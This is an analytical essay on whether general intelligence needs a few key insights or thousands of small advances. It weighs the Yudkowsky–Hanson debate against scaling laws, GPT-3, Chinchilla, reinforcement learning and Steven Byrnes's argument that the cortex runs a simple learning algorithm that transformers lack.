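Hanson thought that a machine needs to know a great deal before it can learn quickly. He got this idea from Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s built Eurisko, a program that modified some of its own rules for finding solutions. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and he started Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand in a form that a program can reason with. For example, a person records that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers through a relation that means "works as". Cyc's makers now claim it has 25 million such statements.

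Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible and admired the size and scope of what Cyc had collected (pp. 225–227). Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count, but he thought the rest of its knowledge was only English words that the programmers understood and the program didn't (p. 228). Hanson objected that people would fail this test too, because someone who heard and spoke only random symbols could no longer hold a conversation (p. 229).

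A language model does well on Yudkowsky's test. Each token enters the network as an arbitrary number, and the model would learn just as much if engineers shuffled the numbers before training. It learns from how tokens occur together in trillions of words of text, without labels written by a programmer.

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, but Hanson's broader point about content held up better. Hanson wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture (p. 341). Yudkowsky asked whether human babies don't do just that. Hanson answered that babies are born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, that parents direct their attention to useful things, and that people also "just tell them lots of stuff". By information he meant anything that helps a learner focus attention well, not only facts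 such as the capital of France. He thought an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage" (pp. 341–342).

Pretraining is a way of doing that. The text that language models learn from is the record of what people have already noticed, explained and argued about, so it isn't raw data in Hanson's sense. Hanson overestimated how hard it would be to load that content into a machine. He thought programmers would need to encode it by hand, at least until the system could read for itself. Instead, a simple architecture absorbed it by learning to predict the next word, using far more human knowledge than Yudkowsky thought necessary.

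### Hanson's test and the models of 2026

After AlphaGo Zero, Hanson proposed judging the need for complexity by the strongest and broadest systems that exist. He thought the human brain was arguably one of them, and that artificial ones would provide more evidence once people built them.

The size of an AI system depends on what one measures. A programmer can write a basic transformer in a few hundred lines of code, but the learned parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than 10,000 times the 75 megabytes that Yudkowsky allowed for the useful part of the human genome. Measuring a brain raises the same problem, since one could count either its genes or what it has learned.

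The parameter count probably overstates how much information a model needs. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that models with about 13 billion parameters were starting to match previous-generation models ten times their size. But 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes, about 350 times Yudkowsky's figure for the genome, so models seem to need a lot of detail even after considerable compression.

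But Hanson was worried about a somewhat different kind of complexity, that of ordinary software, which programmers have to manage themselves. By contrast, a single training procedure sets all 405 billion parameters. A system can therefore be very complicated without being correspondingly hard to invent, and Hanson's test, as he stated it, doesn't distinguish complexity from difficulty of invention.

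The short code also leaves out a lot of human work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that developers have to decide how much of the training text should be computer code or scientific papers and how many languages to include, relying partly on know-how that is hard to explain. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for data, fewer for architecture and more for infrastructure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. So the work of building these models looks much as Hanson expected. The hardest part for him to predict would have been that all these people are improving one simple design that covers so many subjects.

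### The 2023 scorecard

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the debate for predictions that later events could check. For each one, it assessed whose followers would have been more surprised by the 15 years after the debate. It used a single document to avoid cherry-picking either man's best or worst statements.

They sided with Yudkowsky on Cyc and gave him less credit for expecting AI to arrive before whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running a copy of it on a computer. Hanson had thought emulation slightly more likely to come first, but both men said they were very uncertain about dates.

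Hanson predicted better than Yudkowsky how AI designs would develop. In 2008 AI researchers were using many incompatible architectures, and Yudkowsky thought this would keep systems from sharing much. Hanson replied that most new technologies begin in a confusing variety of styles and then settle on one that later seems obvious, as cars did after people had tried steam (p. 339). AI then settled on neural networks, and largely on transformers. An improvement to transformers now helps with speech, language and images, whereas Yudkowsky had expected improvements made in one project to stay there.

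The reviewer also judged that Hanson was clearly right that AIs could trade what they have learned. Yudkowsky had predicted that even two AIs with the same architecture would form their concepts separately, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language" (p. 278). But engineers routinely take what one network has learned about images or text and build it into another system. They can also average the parameters of two image generators that started from the same model and get a sensible mixture of both.

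Some commenters thought this verdict was backwards. One said that averaging worked only for image generators, and that two language models had no good way to exchange knowledge except by training on each other's outputs. Another thought that developers mostly retrain from scratch and throw away a surprising amount, which would fit Yudkowsky's view better. They have a point. Hanson was right that AI projects would share designs, hardware and finished components. His expectation that they would build up a common stock of learned content is less well supported, since most new models still relearn their content from human text.

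Hanson's last clear win was on compute. The reviewer's main example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks. They thought the most important thing about it was that it ran on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network in a week. The reviewer found it harder to judge how much human content matters, but leaned towards Hanson if language models turn out to matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does.

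Overall, they thought Hanson had done a little better, and that a reasonable person could call it anything from a tie to a big win for him. However, most of these predictions were about whether one project could race ahead of the others, not about how many insights intelligence takes. Some of Hanson's wins also fit the few-insights view. One change to one architecture that helps with speech, language and images is an insight in the sense of improving many tasks. Hanson predicted that designs would converge because people copy what works, but Yudkowsky could equally say that they converged because there was a general method to find.

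### Minds as bundles of specialised programs

Some evolutionary psychologists have reached a view similar to Hanson's by studying the human mind. John Tooby, one of the field's founders, argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that evolution instead combined many "idiot savants", each very good at one kind of problem, such as judging distances, reading faces or avoiding contagion. The combined mind is clever over a wider range than any one of its programs, but is still stupid about some things.

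Tooby also explained why these programs are hard to combine. The mind has to know when each one is useful and when to switch it off. The programs may store information in different forms, so something has to translate between them. They can also conflict, as they did when Tooby got stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, terrified of falling but needing to keep climbing to reach safety. Natural selection could solve these problems because it tested the programs together, by how well they controlled behaviour.

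The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in 2022, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can calculate an overall score. Pinker accepted that this score is useful for comparing people, but he likened it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works. He thought researchers should study particular mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching, instead of combining them into a single quantity called intelligence. In his opinion, AI's successes had come from engineering aimed at specific problems.

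Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, replied with the example of the computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations. Those abilities have little in common, but the same machine provides all of them. This is a good reply to the claim that different abilities need different machines, but a weaker argument for few insights, because a computer needs separate software for music and calendars, and people spent decades writing it.

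The best-known objection to the specialised-programs view is that people master fields their ancestors never encountered. Natural selection cannot have favoured a program for chemistry or theoretical physics, since nobody did either until recently. A defender of the view can answer that specialised programs can be combined, just as a carpenter can use a saw, a drill and a screwdriver to build furniture that the toolmaker never thought of. People might do chemistry by combining programs that evolved for tracking objects, counting and talking.

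This answer works, but it makes the number of programs important. A commenter on Aaronson's post cited the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's idea that human thought relies on five limited abilities, including reasoning about objects. If five programs and a good way of combining them are enough for chemistry, the specialised-programs view is closer to Yudkowsky's ten insights than to Hanson's thousands.

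A transformer's attention heads start out with the same design and specialise only during training, so a mind can consist of many specialised programs even if its builders designed none of them. Tooby may be right that a capable mind is a bundle of idiot savants, but a single method could still produce the bundle.

### Hanson after ChatGPT

Hanson kept his position after large language models succeeded. In *AI Risk Again*, posted in March 2023 after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, he argued from the historical pattern that single ventures and innovations have always been small compared with the world economy. He wrote that the most worried people expected one small venture to stumble on an innovation so potent that the venture would outgrow everyone else put together. In July 2024 he revisited the 2008 arguments with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Shapira reported in *Robin Hanson and Liron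 Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that Hanson still put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, while Shapira's own figure was around 50 percent.

Hanson's argument from economic history is about how far one team can get ahead, and its strength doesn't depend on whether language models are simple or complicated inside. In that argument, he doesn't treat them as evidence for or against his view of how many insights intelligence takes. His older forecasts are easier to check against language models. In 2017 he estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, averaged over everything people do. Progress since then has been much faster, which is some evidence against the many-pieces view, because a method that learns many skills in one training run doesn't have to wait for someone to build each piece.

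According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would change his mind if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or especially evidence of important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates.

Whether the transformer was a lumpy innovation depends on when one measures its effects. In 2017 it was a good but not revolutionary result in translation. Its much larger effects came over the following years, as companies added compute, text and many smaller improvements. Hanson could reasonably say that innovation usually works this way, and his opponents could reply that the later additions worked so well only because the design was good.

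The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that there will be no such moments. Its author describes solving some hard problems by working steadily until nothing was left to do, without an "aha" moment, and wonders whether people will look back after general intelligence is achieved and be unable to find the key insights. That would be the strongest version of Hanson's view, but it already looks a little too strong, since almost any history of the past ten years of AI would include the transformer.

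## The case that a simple recipe plus scale is enough

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" that progress in AI depends mostly on a short list of ingredients and very little on clever new techniques. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed this, and he went through the list (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). The first four are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and variety of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is a training objective that keeps working as everything else grows, such as predicting text or earning a reward for reaching a goal. The last two are techniques that keep the calculations inside a very large network numerically stable.

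This is the bluntest form of the scaling view. A company can buy more of the first four ingredients, and the other three are ideas that people already had. The transformer isn't on the list. Amodei meant the hypothesis to cover more than language models, since other researchers were then scaling up game-playing programs and robots. He told Patel that he had seen little since then that contradicted it.

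### The lesson from 70 years of AI

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In each of four areas, he wrote, researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and a more general method that used far more compute overtook theirs.

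In chess, programs that relied on deep search beat programs built on human ideas about the game, and a deep-search program defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs searched images for edges or simple solid shapes. Researchers have since replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

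Sutton's explanation is that the price of compute falls exponentially, but a typical research project is too short to benefit much. Researchers therefore treat compute as fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve the program. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute becomes available, and only some methods can use it. He named two that can, search and learning.

Sutton wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that programmers should therefore build only the methods that can find this complexity. Cyc, with its millions of handwritten statements, is a good example of the approach he was warning against. He agreed with Hanson that a mind contains a great deal, and with Yudkowsky that a programmer should have to supply very little of it.

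The essay is limited evidence that scale is enough. Sutton picked four areas where the pattern held and did not look for areas where it failed. Each success of the general methods was also confined to one area. Deep search, for example, produced a superb chess player that could do nothing else. Sutton also wanted machines that can discover things as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have discovered. Language models learn from a record of human discoveries, so it isn't obvious that they follow his advice, and he later doubted that they are the right thing to scale.

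### Why predicting text might teach everything else

Neither Amodei's list nor Sutton's history explains why a single objective should produce many different skills. Gwern Branwen gives the most detailed explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay responding to GPT-3. He argues that what people write depends on facts, logic, cause and effect, and guesses about what other people are thinking. A network can predict some text from surface patterns, but to keep improving, it has to model whatever produced the text.

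Gwern illustrated this with a hypothetical network whose loss he measured in bits per character. Predicting a fair coin toss gives a loss of one bit. A network that has learned nothing treats all 256 possible characters as equally likely, so its loss is 8 bits per character.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes |
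| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order to write "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, with a few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | What people can do |

The skills people value most are near the bottom of the table, where each one barely changes the loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that chooses between "he" and "she" at random has one bit of loss on that word. The sentence has 73 characters, so getting the pronoun right saves only about 0.014 bits per character. Late in training, a small drop in loss can therefore reflect a large gain in understanding.

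Gwern thought that small networks trained on little data memorise the text, because a table of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room than a general procedure for addition. But the internet contains far too many sums for any network to store, so with enough data the most compact way to predict them is to add. The same is true of every other regularity in the text, so a network trained on varied enough text ends up with many skills that nobody chose in advance.

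Gwern used the name "strong scaling hypothesis" for the claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to handle all the data. He thought DeepMind's researchers held a weaker version, in which they would need a great deal of compute but would also have to invent the parts of a mind one by one.

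He also explained why he had doubted the strong version before GPT-3. A perfect predictor of human text would have to be intelligent, but that doesn't mean any real network would get close. It might need more text than exists, use up its capacity on trivia, or need a different architecture to handle abstract ideas. Theorists already had algorithms that solve AI in principle but need a computer bigger than the universe. Only experiments with larger networks can answer these objections, not arguments about ideal prediction.

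### The scaling laws and GPT-3

The scaling-law study that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 covered transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so shape hardly mattered. Size mattered more, and doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5 percent. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Scaling therefore looks inefficient unless Gwern was right that a small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in capability.

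In May 2020, OpenAI reported a much larger test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained eight transformers of the same basic design, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. To test GPT-3 on a task, they usually put 10 to 100 solved examples before a new question and let the model continue the text, a method they called few-shot learning.

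GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80 percent of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems and fewer than 10 percent of anything harder. To check for memorisation, OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

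GPT-3 also did well on less mechanical tasks. It scored 65 percent on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the US college entrance exam, where the average applicant scored 57 percent. Readers asked to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 86 percent for articles from a deliberately bad model. But none of the eight models could restore a word spelled backwards, and GPT-3 struggled on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another.

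The gap in arithmetic between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters is the best early evidence for the scaling view, because nobody added an idea about how to do sums to the larger one. It shows that scale can supply an ability the designers did not build in, though not that every ability will arrive this way. GPT-3 got three-quarters of four-digit sums wrong, so it had not fully learned the procedure for addition and was at best partway to what Gwern described.

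Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled in 2022 that the consensus had been that building a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains in test scores was a waste. Gwern was more impressed, partly because he thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. But his figure for GPT-2 is in bits, and the formula he used for GPT-3 appears to be in nats, which use natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. GPT-3's new skills therefore seem to have come with an even smaller drop in loss than he thought, which fits his argument but makes his projections for later models less reliable.

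The advice Kaplan and colleagues gave in 2020 on how to spend compute turned out to be wrong. For a tenfold increase, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* fitted curves to more than 400 models and recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. It attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the parameter adjustments shrink during training. The 2020 study had used the same schedule for every run, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs. Most of its models were also much smaller than those in the later paper.

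The new rule of thumb was about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had used fewer than 2 and Gopher about 1. Chinchilla, which used 20, scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. That was more than 7 points above Gopher, with about the same training compute.

The largest models had the wrong ratio of parameters to training data for about two years, even though the 2020 curves had looked smooth over many orders of magnitude. It seems fair to reply, in defense of the scaling view, that Amodei's list already included the amount of data and that the correction required no new idea about minds. But the correction did take hundreds of training runs and close attention to a detail of the learning-rate schedule, which is how Hanson expected most progress to happen.

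### Why Yudkowsky and Hanson can both claim GPT-3

The scaling view combines parts of both men's positions, as the table shows.

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Scaling view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big insights | About ten more, as of 2011 | Rare, and dependent on thousands of small ones | A few, mostly found |
| One design for many subjects | Yes | Unlikely; simple tools combined in complicated ways | Yes |
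| Compute | Less important than algorithms | A main source of ability | The main source of further ability |
| Human content | Mostly dispensable with the right architecture | Essential | Essential, as training data |

Yudkowsky can rightly point to GPT-3's simple design and wide range of abilities, and Hanson to how much compute and human writing its training took. GPT-3 is therefore better evidence for the scaling view over either man's view than for choosing between the two.

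On compute, proponents of scaling can sound a lot like Hanson, who had credited most AI successes to cheaper hardware. In his talk *Human Level AI by 2030?*, Jared Kaplan, the physicist who co-led the 2020 scaling study, attributed AI progress mainly to growing resources, with "complex algorithms replaced by 'scaling up'". Gwern also thought the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, whereas Yudkowsky had attributed the difference between humans and other primates mostly to algorithms.

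### The steps added since 2020

GPT-3 in its original form could only continue a text. Developers have since added several steps to the recipe, many of which Steven Byrnes, the defender of the missing-core view, sorted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

- training on human preferences, so that a model follows instructions and gives useful answers
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so that it reasons at length before answering
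- tools, such as web search, and the interfaces around them
- longer contexts, which let it use more text at once and serve as a kind of working memory
- images and other kinds of input besides text
- better training data, including material from paid experts and from larger models.

If these are new insights, then by 2020 researchers had not yet found most of what they needed. But some of them are clearly refinements. For example, the original transformer could in principle take in a text of any length, but long texts required too much memory to be practical. A form of attention from 2019 needed much less memory but worked less well, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. Tools mostly extend what a model can act on.

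Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it seems to have helped with a wide range of problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model ability began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI cautioned in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

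Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that the techniques used in modern AI mostly bring out or direct intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, pretraining a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledges that modern AI might look from a distance like ordinary software, with a different technique for each ability.

Amodei answers that reinforcement learning is another case of the same recipe. He told Patel that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He also expects reinforcement learning to develop as pretraining did. As he remembered it, GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and did not generalise well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages, and he was struck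 that it could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests and has expanded to code and many other tasks, and he expects this variety to produce the same kind of generalisation.

Reinforcement learning was not a new idea in 2024, which helps his case. Sutton had already named learning as one of the two methods that scale, and AlphaGo Zero had shown what self-play could do. The new step was applying reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned a great deal from pretraining and could write out its reasoning. This combination probably counts as an insight, though it is also the kind of rearrangement of old ideas that Hanson described.

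The claim that reinforcement learning scales the way pretraining does is more doubtful. Patel pointed out that no public scaling law exists for it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains why it may need far more compute. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. If it gave the right token a probability of 0.44, seeing that token provides about 1.2 bits of information. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model may write a million tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. A bit about how to finish a long task may be much more useful than a bit about the next word, but probably not a million times more useful in every case.

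Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seem to have become more capable even at the same pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve…*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated in November 2026 that scores on Epoch AI's index rose at a fixed loss about 52 percent as fast as they rose for the best open reasoning models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. So roughly half of the progress seems to have come from something other than better prediction, which gives a rough idea of how much the steps after pretraining contribute. This progress need not have come from new ideas, because developers have also used more compute in those steps. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

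Kaplan (2026) describes the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He still considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not capture skills such as solving science problems and writing code, which models learn in the reinforcement learning stage.

A defender of the scaling view therefore has to choose between two versions of it. If "scale" means lowering the pretraining loss, the view can be tested, but it appears to leave about half of recent progress unexplained. If "scale" means increasing everything on Amodei's list, the view fits nearly all of that progress, but an item as broad as "an objective that scales" could cover almost any successful training method. Amodei was almost certain that the recipe would work for tasks with checkable results, such as programming, and slightly less sure about planning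 a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

He also conceded that it is a puzzle why models need far more words to learn from than people do. He guessed that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, since a network starts from random numbers while a baby's brain comes with much of its wiring in place. But evolution passes on its results through the genome, which holds far less information than a large model's parameters. If evolution is why people need so few words, it probably gave them a better way of learning rather than a large stock of knowledge.

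## The case that a simple core exists but transformers lack it

Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that intelligence is fundamentally simple, but he thinks AI companies have been scaling up the wrong algorithm. He studies how the brain computes because he expects dangerous AI to work in a similar way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering. The essay drew a long and often critical discussion.

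He uses "general intelligence" to mean more than the ability to pass exams. A group of people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without help from any other kind of mind. AI systems still need people to assign tasks and keep the project on track. Most employees also need managers for this, as one commenter objected, but a group of people can supply its own managers.

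Byrnes expects a program with the core to need very little compute. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and he thinks a thousandth of that would be enough to reach human level from scratch, on something like a single gaming graphics card. Another commenter's rough figure for what a human brain computes in a lifetime, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, is fifteen times Byrnes's estimate. A brain also has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. Even if Byrnes is badly wrong about the hardware, a simple core could still exist.

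### From one brain design to a simple core

Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that people rely on for seeing, speaking and planning. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the whole sheet starts out random and runs more or less one learning algorithm, and that each region specializes according to what it learns.

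For readers who doubt this, he argues from the genome, as Yudkowsky did. People have about 25,000 genes, which must also specify hair follicles and the rest of the body, so the brain's algorithm can't be very long. But this limit is loose. A commenter guessed that about one megabyte of DNA describes the brain, which at 50 characters a line would be 20,000 lines of code, far more than a basic transformer needs.

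He then points out that this one design, without modification, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. A reader disputed the farming example because hunter-gatherers already burned land and encouraged useful plants. Rockets are a better example, though people built them only after thousands of years of accumulating knowledge, which Hanson would emphasise.

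Byrnes uses practical examples to explain what he thinks is missing. People can get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours by trying it, without a research project first. But when he asks people who expect language models to become generally intelligent how an AI would learn to run a restaurant, they describe collecting emails and files from successful owners or building a simulated restaurant for training, neither of which is how human owners learn the job.

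The last step is that nobody knows how the cortex does it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about its layers, and their simulations based on these theories are toy models. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory could be turned into a program with human abilities, and since no such program exists, an important learning algorithm must still be undiscovered.

One commenter replied that even the right algorithm would look useless without a childhood, since children raised without human contact don't become scientists. Byrnes changed his wording to allow for this but still thought a suitable training environment would be easy to set up. A bigger gap is that the argument shows only that neuroscientists lack a theory of the cortex. Engineers might have stumbled on much the same algorithm as the cortex's without recognising it.

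### How uniform the cortex is

The idea of a single cortical algorithm predates modern AI. In 1978 the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the cortex perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in what they connect to. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on ferrets in Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. Researchers surgically rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. In 2000 they reported that this region had developed cells tuned to the angle of a line, arranged in a map like the one in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets also responded to light as something they saw, even when only the rewired region could process it.

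These experiments are good evidence that input does much to shape a cortical region. They are weaker evidence that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, because sight and hearing are both senses, and the experiments didn't test whether auditory cortex could learn to plan or reason.

Later anatomical work also found more variety than Mountcastle expected. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2008 that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold among primate species. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in individual cells from two regions of the mouse cortex. The regions shared nearly all their types of inhibitory cells, which quieten other cells, but most types of excitatory cells appeared in only one region. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) presents the brain's cellular diversity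 as a possible source of ideas for better AI.

This variety is compatible with Byrnes's view, since he calls the cortex only "more-or-less" uniform. One algorithm could run with different settings in different places. But each extra setting that matters makes the core a little less simple.

The cortex's uniformity also doesn't help him against the scaling view. A transformer starts from random numbers too, and it becomes good at text or images depending on its training data. A uniform cortex would be evidence for a simple core, but it would leave open whether transformers already have it.

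### Objections about the brain

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thought transformers mostly did have the simple core. They quoted Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". They also suspected Byrnes of a bias toward undiscovered algorithms. In their view, attention and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, are simple, but people who know how they work find them disappointing. An unknown algorithm can seem simpler and deeper just because nobody has had to write it down.

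The commenter added that several other architectures match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests gains come mainly from scale. Someone else replied that the whole family of methods might share a limit, and thought any good learner would pick up the patterns transformers find, because those patterns are everywhere, so a brain could learn them and much else.

The charge of bias seems fair, since nobody can measure how simple an unseen algorithm is. But people learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, so the brain must do something better. The difference could be a new kind of algorithm or a more efficient version of a familiar one.

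Another commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help select actions), disagreed with Byrnes. They thought the cortex, like a transformer, builds a large predictive model of the world, and that language models lack the machinery below the cortex. General intelligence would then be a language model with some extra parts. Byrnes effectively answered this in a different thread, where he wrote that the cortex is the "secret sauce" and that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people who build them. His examples were feedback loops and learning from errors in predicted reward. This is a reason to doubt that the other components contain something unknown, but it isn't evidence that the cortex does.

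Other readers asked how simple the core had to be, since the genome has room for, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works in small steps, so each one was probably useful when it appeared, and engineers might also collect them gradually. A reader more sympathetic to Byrnes replied that inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies the parts of a finished engine one at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

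Byrnes agreed that a program like the brain would need many parts, but thought it would do nothing that language models can't until nearly all the essential parts were working. The long list of small improvements behind language models didn't worry him, because he attributed it mainly to their reliance on data and compute, which he discussed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The disagreement about twenty innovations matters a great deal for how suddenly such an AI would arrive, but less for how many insights intelligence takes, because twenty is twice Yudkowsky's guess of about ten and far below Hanson's thousands.

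If a simple core exists, there must also be a reason nobody has found it, with so much money at stake. Byrnes answered that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find. People had wheels and suitcases long before they put them together, and researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a fairly simple framework. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs, he pointed out, look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. The failure to find a simple core so far is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

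### The argument from imitation

Byrnes bases his claim that transformers lack the core on how language models learn. If people write a certain thing in a certain context, pretraining makes the model write it there too. He calls this imitative learning and contrasts it with a conversation, where Alice says "huh?" when she doesn't understand Bob instead of repeating him. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created a sign language of their own. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would ever produce grammar.

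A commenter brought up a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents began to exchange symbols with consistent meanings as they learned to reach goals together, with no human text to copy. The experiment shows that neural networks can invent a simple code, but it supports Byrnes's suspicion that imitation is the wrong way to get one.

If he is right, the success of transformers is very little evidence about whether a simple core exists. A machine that copies what intelligent people have written will seem equally intelligent about their subjects whether the writing came from a great mass of tools, as Hanson thinks, or from one elegant algorithm. The likelihood ratio between these possibilities is then close to 1, so Yudkowsky can't count GPT-3 as evidence for a simple core.

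Gwern's explanation of scaling conflicts with this view. He thinks the best way to predict what people write is eventually to reproduce the thinking behind it, so enough imitation becomes real thinking. Byrnes has to hold that imitation stops short of this and levels off near what people already know.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation

Newer models also train by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't need a human solution to copy. One reader asked why this wouldn't teach them to solve problems that no person can. Byrnes gave his fullest answer in *LLMs Are (Still) Mostly Powered by Imitative Learning, Not RL* (2026). He accepts that this training makes a huge practical difference, but argues that imitation contributes far more to what the models can do.

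One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning provides very little information per unit of compute. He estimates that even if it took half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. This fits the order of events described by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in which much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, and the large shift to reinforcement learning came later.

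Byrnes also pointed out that models still reason in mostly readable language. A checker that looks only at the answer gives no reward for readable reasoning, so a model shaped mainly by such rewards should drift towards gibberish. A commenter thought this was weak evidence, because mathematicians also write down their insights in ordinary words, however strange the thinking behind them, and a model could do a lot of new computation between one word and the next.

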